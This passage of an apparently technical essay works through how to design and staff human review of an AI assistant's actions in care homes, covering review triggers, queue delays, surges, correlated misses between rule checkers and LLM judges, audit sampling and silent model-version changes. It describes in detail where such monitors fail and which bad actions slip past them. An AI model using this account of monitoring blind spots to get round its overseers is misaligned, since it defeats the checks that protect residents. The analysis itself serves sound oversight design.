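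It also misses the suspicious transfers, where the model is confident that the rule is wrong. The example is slightly unfair because the model's confidence in those cases is exactly 0.9. A trigger for confidence of *at most* 0.9 would send 600 cases to review, at a total cost of 14,200. But if the model were more certain that the transfers were wrong and scored them at 0.05, that trigger would miss them too.

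Confidence triggers have a sound basis in another setting. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, with calibrated scores, perfect reviewers and a fixed number of reviews, reviewing the cases nearest 0.5 gets the most decisions right. That result assumes that the model's verdict takes effect and that every error counts the same, and neither is true for the care homes. Even if the company cared only about the number of errors, it should rank cases by D, because the 500 cases with the highest D contain 250 errors and the borderline messages contain 200.

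The margin trigger requires a fifth as many reviews as the confidence trigger and catches fewer than half as many errors, but it removes 77% of the cost. Weighting by stakes then adds the 1,000 ordinary transfers to the review queue. Only 10 of them are wrong, so reviewers read an average of 100 transfers for each error they find. At 5 per review, finding each error costs 500 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so the reviews are worthwhile on these figures, though tedious.

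### How much depends on one loss figure

If a wrongly permitted transfer costs 400 instead of 1,000, the expected loss on an ordinary transfer is 0.01 × 400 = 4, which is less than the cost of a review. The stakes-weighted trigger therefore no longer sends the 1,000 ordinary transfers to review, and its volume falls from 1,100 to 100. It now selects the same cases as the margin trigger, so both have a total cost of 7,700. This switch happens at a loss of 500 per wrongly permitted transfer.

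Underestimating this figure can cost more than overestimating it. If the true loss is 400 and the company uses 1,000, it spends 5,000 on reviews that prevent 4,000 of harm, leaving it 1,000 worse off. If the true loss is 1,000 and it uses 400, it saves 5,000 on reviews but suffers 10,000 of harm, leaving it 5,000 worse off. A company that is unsure should lean towards the higher figure if it has enough reviewers.

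Small errors in the scores have the same effect. If 0.4% of ordinary transfers were wrong instead of 1%, reviewing them would again not be worthwhile. In the other direction, raising the loss on a borderline message from 10 to 13 would add 500 reviews. Scores and losses in a real log vary more, so the review volume would change less abruptly. The company should still recompute the volume for several plausible losses before it hires anyone.

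The table also makes high review volumes look better than they are, because it assumes that reviewers stay accurate however much they read. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with reviewers who tire, escalating everything let more dangerous actions through than escalating 64% to 72%.

### From cases to reviewers

If a review takes four minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, one person can handle 360 / 4 = 90 cases a day. The margin trigger requires two reviewers, the confidence trigger six and the stakes-weighted trigger 13. Choosing a loss of 1,000 instead of 400 therefore raises the number of reviewers needed from two to 13.

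Thirteen people can handle 1,170 cases a day, which seems enough for 1,100. But cases arrive unevenly, and a queue forms whenever several come at once. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, gives the standard formula for the average wait:

W = P / (cμ − λ).

λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number each can handle per hour, and P is the probability that a new case finds everyone busy. With 1,100 cases over six hours, λ is about 183 and cμ is 13 × 15 = 195. P comes to about 0.77, and the average wait is about four minutes. If volume rose by 5% and stayed there, the wait would be about 23 minutes. *SARC* draws the conclusion that a designer cannot set the trigger without also setting the staffing, and that escalation fails if the wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone.

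The formula assumes a typical spread of review times. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula for a single reviewer, in which the average wait is proportional to 1 + v, where v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. Suppose 95% of reviews take two minutes and the other 5% take 42 because the reviewer has to phone a family. The mean is still four minutes, but v is 4.75, so the average wait is 5.75 times as long as it would be if every review took exactly four minutes. A few suspected coercion cases could delay every late message behind them.

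The timing of shifts can matter more than the number of reviewers. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which it goes through unless an analyst has refused it. When the simulated analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts from one rule expired before anyone looked at them. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when payments arrived cut that to 2%. The simulation's review times were assumptions, but the lesson carries over. A rule against messages after 9 pm, for example, produces all its disagreements after 9 pm, when reviewers who leave at five are not there to handle them.

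### Setting a budget instead of a price

The company could start from the reviewers it has and ask which cases they should see. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers Using ROC Analysis*, set out three ways to build a classifier that leaves some cases undecided, and tested the method on 15 public datasets:

- The *cost-based* model puts a price on each undecided case, as Chow's rule does.
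- The *bounded-abstention* model sets a maximum share of undecided cases and minimises the loss on the rest.
- The *bounded-improvement* model sets a maximum loss and leaves as few cases undecided as possible. This resembles the limit on losses in conformal risk control.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which sets a threshold on the expected loss and chooses at random among cases exactly at the threshold. In the care homes, the threshold applies to D × loss.

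Suppose the company caps reviews at 5% of actions, or 500 a day. It first reviews the 50 suspicious transfers, which have an expected loss of 900 each, and then the 50 safe-return messages, which have an expected loss of 18 each. It uses the remaining 400 reviews on randomly selected ordinary transfers, which have an expected loss of 10 each. This catches 94 errors on average, and the day costs 11,700, compared with 59,600 under the confidence trigger for the same number of reviews.

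Capping reviews at 500 selects the same cases as setting the cost of each review at 10. The company is therefore valuing its reviewers' time at 10 per review, perhaps without noticing, although it records 5 in its accounts. If 5 is right, the company should hire enough people to review all 1,100 cases. If there are no more nurses to hire, 10 is closer to the real cost, because each review takes the place of another.

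A cap on reviews is useful because the company knows how many reviewers it has, but it is hard to say how much loss each review should count as. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) uses a cap for that reason. The company still has to estimate losses to decide which cases to review. If it used its 500 reviews on the cases with the highest D and ignored the stakes, the day's losses would total 14,100, because 400 reviews would go to borderline messages.

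#### Separate caps

A single cap on undecided cases can affect some kinds of case much more than others. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares an overall cap with separate caps for each class, using four public datasets in which positives were the smaller class and usually the worse one to miss. In the most imbalanced dataset, on abalone, 8% of the examples were positive. An overall cap of 10% left 29.7% of those positives undecided. Raising the cap to 30% left 72.9% undecided, and the classifier correctly identified only 25.7% of the remaining positives. With a separate 30% cap for each class, it left 28.2% of the positives undecided and correctly identified 82.9% of the rest.

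Most of that difference came from how harmful the researchers assumed each kind of error to be. The overall cap did so badly when they treated both kinds as equally harmful. When they treated a missed positive as twice as harmful, the overall cap's detection rate at 10% was 77.8%, against 78.2% for separate caps. At 30%, separate caps still did better, with 82.9% against 72.8%. Separate caps are therefore useful mainly to someone who can't say how harmful each error is.

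For the care homes, separate caps would ensure that a wave of suspicious transfers could never stop reviewers from seeing blocked messages altogether. If the company capped reviews at 5% of permitted actions and 5% of forbidden ones, reviewers would see 477 permitted actions and 22 forbidden ones, and the day's cost would rise only slightly, from 11,700 to 11,929.

### What happens in a surge

A price per review and a cap on the number of reviews select the same cases only while the workload stays the same. Suppose every group of cases grows to 2.5 times its usual size for a day, and the company has staff for 1,100 reviews.

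A fixed threshold of 5 on D × loss now sends 2,750 cases to review, which would require 31 reviewers. The outcome depends on how the queue works.

| Policy on the surge day | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, with enough staff | 2,750 | 21,750 |
| Fixed budget, highest-ranked cases | 1,100 | 30,000 |
| Fixed threshold, cases reviewed in order of arrival, the rest denied | 1,100 | 44,700 |
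| Fixed threshold, cases reviewed in order of arrival, the rest given the default verdict | 1,100 | 97,350 |

In the last row, reviewers reach 40% of each group, so most of the suspicious transfers go through without review. Under the fixed budget, reviewers check the same number of cases but skip only ordinary transfers, which are the least valuable to review of the cases above the threshold. This still leaves 1,650 ordinary transfers unreviewed, about 16 of which are wrong.

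The third row applies *SARC*'s requirement that an action counts as denied if no reviewer answers in time. The cost of wrongly refusing a transfer is still 20. Denial is much safer than letting transfers through, but about 1,485 residents wait for money they were entitled to move. Denial doesn't help with the safe-return messages, which the rule was already blocking.

On a quiet day, a fixed budget has the opposite problem. If every group shrank by half, only 550 cases would be worth reviewing. With a budget of 1,100, reviewers would spend the other 550 reviews on borderline messages, newsletters and ordinary messages, at a net cost of 1,540. The company can avoid this by reviewing the highest-ranked cases up to the cap, but stopping early if D × loss falls to 5.

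#### Evidence from a retail simulation

Rath (2026), in *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?*, tested surges in a synthetic shop. The scarce resource was an expensive language model, and no people were involved. A router used estimates of each decision's difficulty and value to choose which products to send to the model. On three peak days out of 30, the number of products rose to 2.5 times the normal level, and a larger share of them were expensive.

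With a fixed threshold, the router sent 70.1% of the truly valuable products to the expensive model on peak days. With a fixed daily budget sized for normal days, it sent 16.2%. Maintaining coverage with the fixed threshold raised the daily cost almost fourfold, because there were more products and a larger share of them were valuable. A care company can expect something similar at Christmas, when families send more money and more messages.

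Rath recommends an elastic budget that grows with the day's total estimated value. On peak days its results were identical to those of the fixed threshold, but only because the cap had grown so much that it never took effect. This works for a language model, which can answer more calls for more money. A company can't bring in 18 extra nurses by nine in the morning, so an elastic budget for human review still requires a way to find the extra staff. Each result also comes from a single random run.

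#### Evidence from a simulated fraud team

*PixSim* is closer to the care homes because its reviewers are people with a limited shift. Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed rule with one that raised its threshold as the queue grew. The fixed rule sent payments above one score to analysts and blocked those above a higher score outright.

With six analysts, victims lost 12.1% of their money under the fixed rule and 22.1% under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, the losses were nearly equal, at 32.0% and 31.4%, although 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12% of the queue-aware rule's. An exploratory run had suggested that the queue-aware rule would do better with four analysts, but ten further runs, with the test chosen in advance, did not confirm this. These results suggest that a shortage of analysts removes the advantage of a fixed threshold. It is unclear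 how much of the fixed rule's lead came from its outright blocks, which the queue-aware rule did not have.

The simulation also shows when ranking is safer than a threshold. The researchers added noise to the fraud score until many payments scored near the maximum. The queue-aware rule could not raise its threshold above 0.999, so too many alerts entered the queue, 99% of them expired, and 74.6% of the money was lost. A ranking version, which alerted a shrinking share of the highest-ranked payments, lost 40.7%. It did slightly worse than the threshold version in ordinary conditions and also failed at the highest noise level. Moral scores that all fall between 0.95 and 0.99, like the Reddit model's, would pile up in the same way.

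#### Ranking cases that have not arrived yet

If reviewers are supposed to take the day's highest-ranked cases, they can't know which cases those are until the day is over. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) studies this problem for fraud inspectors, who can check only a set share of transactions and have to choose them as they arrive. The company could set each morning's threshold from the previous weeks' scores, so that the expected number of reviews matches what the staff can handle, and raise it during the day if the queue grows. Reviewers could also rank transfers in batches, because transfers can wait an hour, though a message about a resident's safe return can't wait nearly that long.

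A designer could also train the ranking for this purpose. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and Baesens (2022) argue in *A new perspective on classification* that training a model to classify cases doesn't account for how many cases investigators can handle. They instead trained a model to rank cases by expected profit under limited and uncertain capacity, and its rankings produced more profit than the classifier's across a range of applications.

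In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue skips any draft whose risk of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises as delay becomes more harmful. In one of their examples, it rose from 0.11 to 0.33 when the share of risky drafts went up. Raising the threshold in a surge is rational, but it means reviewers skip drafts they would have checked on a calmer day, just when more drafts are bad. The alternative is to reduce the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when cases exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. For example, the company could stop the assistant from sending newsletters and reminders for an afternoon, which would do little harm.

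### Which errors a reviewer can correct

Ranking by D × loss assumes that a review always puts the error right. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, drop that assumption. They score each case by

review value = r · a · h / q,

where r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, a is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review. (They write a as c.) D takes the place of r in the care homes, and the loss takes the place of h.

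Their test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had put errors into the other 360. Some errors were easy to correct, such as a wrong number when the right one was in the table, and others were hard, such as a claim that went beyond its evidence. Reviewers could see 20% of the answers, or 144.

| Result with 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
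|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left after correction | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Correctable errors selected, approximately | 43 | 102 |

With 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed. Both rankings found about as many errors as that limit allowed, but they differed in which errors they found. Ranking by review value also left fewer uncorrected errors at review budgets of 5%, 10% and 40%, and when the share of wrong answers ranged from 5% to 30%.

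The result follows partly from how the test was set up. The researchers assigned each type of error a value of *a* by hand, and fixed rules, also tied to the type of error, determined which answers counted as correctable, with no human review. When they raised both components of *a* by 0.2 throughout, the advantage disappeared, with 88.8% of errors left against 88.1%. The test shows convincingly that the order of the queue matters even when detection doesn't improve, but it can't show how much a care home would gain.

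On the worked day, the idea matters most for the ordinary transfers. The rules and the model both find nothing wrong with them, and a nurse who reads the same record may not either. If reviewers notice only 40% of the bad ones, 1,000 reviews cost 5,000 and prevent a loss of 4,000. The stakes-weighted trigger's total then rises from 8,700 to 14,700, above the margin trigger's 13,700. The extra 11 reviewers are therefore worth having only if they catch at least half of these errors. The company could find out whether they would by having a few nurses phone the families involved in a sample of transfers, which would also show how long a proper review takes.

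Ranking by ease of correction can leave severe errors in place, which is a serious drawback for moral decisions. In Park and colleagues' test, the review-value ranking raised the harm-weighted share of error left unreviewed from 54.9% to 66.8%. In a breakdown of one run, no reviewer saw any of the answers that stretched a claim beyond its evidence. Similarly, reviewers in a care home could get a queue full of wrong dates and never see the daughter's request for daily summaries, because none of them could settle it quickly. The company should use ease of correction to decide *who* reviews such a case, and keep some of the manager's time for questions that have no quick answer.

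## Finding the errors that no disagreement reveals

Ordering the queue well only helps with cases that enter it. If the rule checker and the learned model both wrongly permit a message, D is small and usually nobody reviews the message. This happens more often when the two modules tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

### How often two checks fail together

Suppose the rules are wrong in a share p of cases and the learned model in a share q. The share in which both are wrong is

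p · q + φ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)),

where φ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, φ is 0 and only the first term remains. The table sets p and q at 10%.

| Correlation φ | Both wrong | Share of the rules' errors that a disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the share of the rules' errors it exposes ranges from nine in ten to about one in three.

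Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in software that checks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. The test included 560 actions that the software should have blocked. One layer was AgentTrust's default rule set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
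|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The judge stopped 68 of the 75 bad actions that the rules let through, so comparing the two would have exposed 91% of the rules' errors. In the second pair, one judge stopped only 30 of the 59 bad actions that the other let through, or 51%. A care home's setup probably resembles the second pair if its "rule checker" is a language model reading the house rules.

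The result for rules and judges is encouraging, but Yang could not establish that their errors are independent. To pass the test, a miss by one layer had to change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed. For one pair, plausible values for this factor ranged from about a third to ten. On risky code snippets collected by another team, the overlap in misses was roughly midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible.

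Independence also helps little if a layer misses many bad actions. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 bad actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud computing. Even if its errors were independent of the judge's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the judge missed. House rules written for messages and payments could miss just as much when the assistant starts handling medicines.

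The results also depend on how the analyst counts requests for human review. One judge asked for review of 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting requests as catches made this judge look better each time. A home that reports its own miss rate should count a request as a catch only if somebody made the right decision in time.

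Better rules don't necessarily reduce shared errors. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through. A care home that edits its rules only after reviewing escalated cases could have a similar problem. Its rules would improve on cases where the model already disagreed with them, but the shared errors would remain.

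Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

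In Hossain and colleagues' tests, using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairing a strong model with a small open-weight one worked better, with an error correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). A weaker model that makes different mistakes may still be useful for triggering human review, provided its false alarms don't overwhelm the reviewers.

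### Agreeing for different reasons

A model can agree with people about a moral case for reasons that will lead it to wrong verdicts later. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared the moral grounds that people and models gave for their verdicts on 500 short cases. In one, somebody is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong, judging the theft itself rather than its relevance to the toll.

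The same difference appeared across the cases about duties and excuses. Annotators most often labeled an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of the time), while the three strongest models labeled it morally wrong 57.0% of the time. Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and models used it much less.

This could produce a shared error in the care home. Suppose a resident asks the assistant not to mention his hospital appointment to his daughter until he has told her himself, and the assistant agrees. No consent form is on file, so the rule forbids a message telling her, and the model gives the message a low score on privacy grounds. A nurse would also withhold it, but because of the promise. A month later, the resident signs a general consent form. The rule now permits the message, and a model that scored it only on privacy gives it a high score. Sending it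 would still break the promise, but no reviewer is alerted because the rule and the model agree.

The study did not test whether different grounds lead to different verdicts in new cases, so this is an inference. People also differed a good deal from one another. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the principles chosen in the duty cases overlapped by 0.27 on average between two annotators and by 0.24 between an annotator and a model. The models overlapped with one another far more (0.48 for the strongest three) and consistently leaned towards different principles than the annotators did, which is better evidence that models and people rely on different grounds. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the grounds a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

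### Facts buried in a long record

The fee reminder has scored low so far because the model accounted for the death of the man's wife. In a real care record, her death might be one line among forty about meals, laundry and a broken hearing aid. If the model fails to account for it, the reminder scores high and the rules permit it, so it goes out.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such facts. In the first experiment, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios, which stated the important facts plainly. Assessors then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models were better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was worse.

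The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones and the morally loaded wording removed. Three of the six models were now worse than the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance that its answer would beat one from a member of the public, down from about 53% in the first experiment. The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

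Irrelevant material can also change the verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. With unpleasant passages, a small Llama model's average probability of choosing the moral action fell by more than 30% even in clear-cut cases, while GPT-4.1's choices changed much less.

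Newer models seem to be less affected by noise. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without added noise. Adding noise often changed a list's length but largely preserved its meaning. The average similarity between lists made with and without noise was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios.

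Stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers warn that a model giving the same generic list every time would pass easily. The similarity score also averages over all the features listed, so it would hardly fall if the model dropped the one that mattered, such as the bereavement in the fee reminder. A home could test for this by taking old cases with one decisive fact, burying that fact in a full care record, and checking how much m changes.

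### Reviewing a random sample

Since no disagreement marks these errors, the company has to look for them in a random sample of the cases that did not trigger a review. O'Herlihy and Català's auditor could find Reddit decisions indefensible even where the model and the moderators agreed. The sampled reviews can happen after the action, so they don't delay anyone's message. Reviewers should judge without seeing either module's verdict, and they need information that the modules lacked, such as what the nurse on duty can tell them. Otherwise they may repeat the modules' error.

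On the worked day, the stakes-weighted trigger left 8,900 actions unreviewed. Suppose 20 of them are serious shared errors, such as a routine reply that confirms visiting hours to a violent husband posing as a doctor. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of the 20 is about

(1 − 300/8,900)²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

An auditor would therefore find no errors on about half of all days. As in fitting a threshold, about 300 sampled cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. Here that means an upper limit of 89 errors a day, more than four times the number supposed.

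Repeating the sample for seven days, or 2,100 reviews, would lower the limit to about 13 a day if reviewers found no serious errors and the rules, the model and the requests stayed the same. But 300 reviews a day would occupy more than three reviewers and cost 1,500, and they would find an average of 0.67 serious errors. Each error found would cost over 2,200, which is more than the loss from a wrongly permitted transfer. The sample is worth that much only if the company uses each error found to correct a rule or the model, which prevents further errors of the same kind.

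#### Uniform or weighted by stakes

A uniform sample gives every action the same chance of selection, so most reviews go to harmless messages. The company could instead sample more heavily where an error would do more harm. Suppose 900 of the 8,900 actions are riskier because they reveal a resident's health or whereabouts, or go to a new contact. A weighted sample might take 200 of those and 100 of the other 8,000.

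| Sample of 300 | Where the 20 errors lie | Expected finds | Chance of finding none | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere | 0.7 | 50% | 24 |
| Weighted | 16 in the riskier group, 4 elsewhere | 3.6 | 2% | 19 |
| Weighted | 4 in the riskier group, 16 elsewhere | 1.1 | 30% | 36 |

The weighted sample finds more errors in both cases. To estimate the total, the company has to multiply each error found by the number of actions it stands for, which is 900/200 = 4.5 in the riskier group and 8,000/100 = 80 elsewhere. If most errors lie outside the riskier group, the estimate depends on a few errors that count as 80 each, and it is less precise than the estimate from the uniform sample.

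Leaving out the correction for uneven sampling gives badly wrong rates. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) checked a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, and sampled some kinds of report more heavily than others. Reviewers found one miss among 28 reports that the model had marked negative, an unweighted rate of 3.6%. After weighting, the miss counted as 4.9 reports and the 27 correct negatives as about 1,477, so the rate was 0.3%.

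Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured how much weighting can reduce the sample size needed. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, sampling by both group and weight was as precise as a random sample about nine times as large. On a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by weight alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but using both weight and group did better.

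The weights in these experiments came from signals such as the classifier's own uncertainty. Uncertainty would be a poor weight for finding shared errors, because the model is often confident when it makes them. An action's potential harm is a better weight because it doesn't depend on the model's score. Every action should also have some chance of selection, because a sample gives no information about groups it excludes.

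*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds that the unflagged sample should include the kinds of cases where the designers expect the monitor to fail. In the care home, those would include promises, recent bereavements and requests typed from a shared account. Even a targeted sample may contain too few errors for a precise estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but still struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations. Its estimates of how many violations the scanner caught remained very uncertain.

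The company might reasonably split its reviews into 100 uniform and 200 weighted ones. The uniform reviews protect against a wrong guess about where the errors are.

### Signs that a trigger has gone wrong

Audit samples work slowly, but the company's ordinary records can reveal some faults within a day or two.

| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews suddenly rise | A new model version, an edited rule, or a real change such as a scam | Re-score a fixed set of old requests. If the scores have moved, the model has changed. If not, compare the new requests with last month's |
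| Reviews suddenly fall | A more lenient model version, or a data source that has stopped responding | Re-score the same set, and count the rule evaluations that lacked a fact |
| Reviewers almost always uphold the default | Inflated values of D, a threshold that is too low, or reviewers who approve without reading | Add old cases with known answers to the queue, and check whether reviewers opened the record |
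| One rule produces most cases | A rule that is too broad or out of date, or a model that misreads it | Review a random sample of that rule's verdicts. Edit the rule if it is usually wrong, and correct the model if it is usually right |

A fall in reviews deserves as much attention as a rise. In the worked example, a new model version that scored ordinary transfers at 0.996 instead of 0.99 would cut the day's reviews from 1,100 to 100 without making any transfer safer.

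The rate at which reviewers uphold the default is hard to interpret without an expected rate to compare it with. If the scores are calibrated and the reviewers are right, the share of defaults they overturn should equal the average D of the cases they see. For the stakes-weighted trigger, that average is 100 in 1,100, so reviewers should uphold about 91% of defaults. For suspicious transfers, they should uphold only 10%.

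An overall rate can therefore hide a serious problem. If tired reviewers began overturning only 25 of the 50 suspicious transfers instead of 45, they would overturn 80 of the day's 1,100 cases instead of 100. The share of defaults upheld would rise only from 91% to 93%, which would be easy to miss. For this reason, Jarmak recommends keeping separate approval records for each type of action, and also recording how often people approve something without opening the evidence. Testing reviewers on old cases with known answers helps to show why they uphold so many defaults. If they get those cases right but still uphold the default in most new ones, D is probably too high. If they get the old cases wrong as well, the cause is more likely to be fatigue or poor instructions.

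### When the model changes

A new model version can shift nearly every score at once. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. The drop from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen was 53 points on 60 papers. Telling the models to rate roughly the top 30% as acceptable didn't help, as the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points.

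The order of the papers changed less than the acceptance rate. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A new version would therefore affect a company less if it reviews a fixed number of the highest-ranked cases than if it uses a fixed threshold. Guo concludes that thresholds need checking against human decisions for each version.

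Changing the model version can also increase shared errors while reducing disagreements. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions, whereas the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. The older model also wrongly flagged 76 of 379 sound actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. Yang ran the two models differently, which explains part of these gaps. A home that moved from the older model to the newer one would see fewer disagreements and fewer wasted reviews, and might not suspect that more bad actions were getting through.

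The company may not know that the version has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response naming the model. Choosing a fixed version may not be enough, because providers may change the software or the model behind it, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The paper also shows that the probabilities a model assigns to each token can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities.

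Re-scoring old cases works with any model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied five version changes among models that mark school essays. All five changed how strictly the models marked, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Re-scoring the same 20 essays detected four of the changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The company could re-score 100 old requests every morning at almost no cost, including some close to the thresholds, where a small shift matters most.

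This check can miss a change that affects only some requests. In Yang's data, the unrequested version answered 79% of the bad actions in one collection and 32% in another. The assistant should therefore record which model produced each score, so the company can compare reviews and audit results by version.
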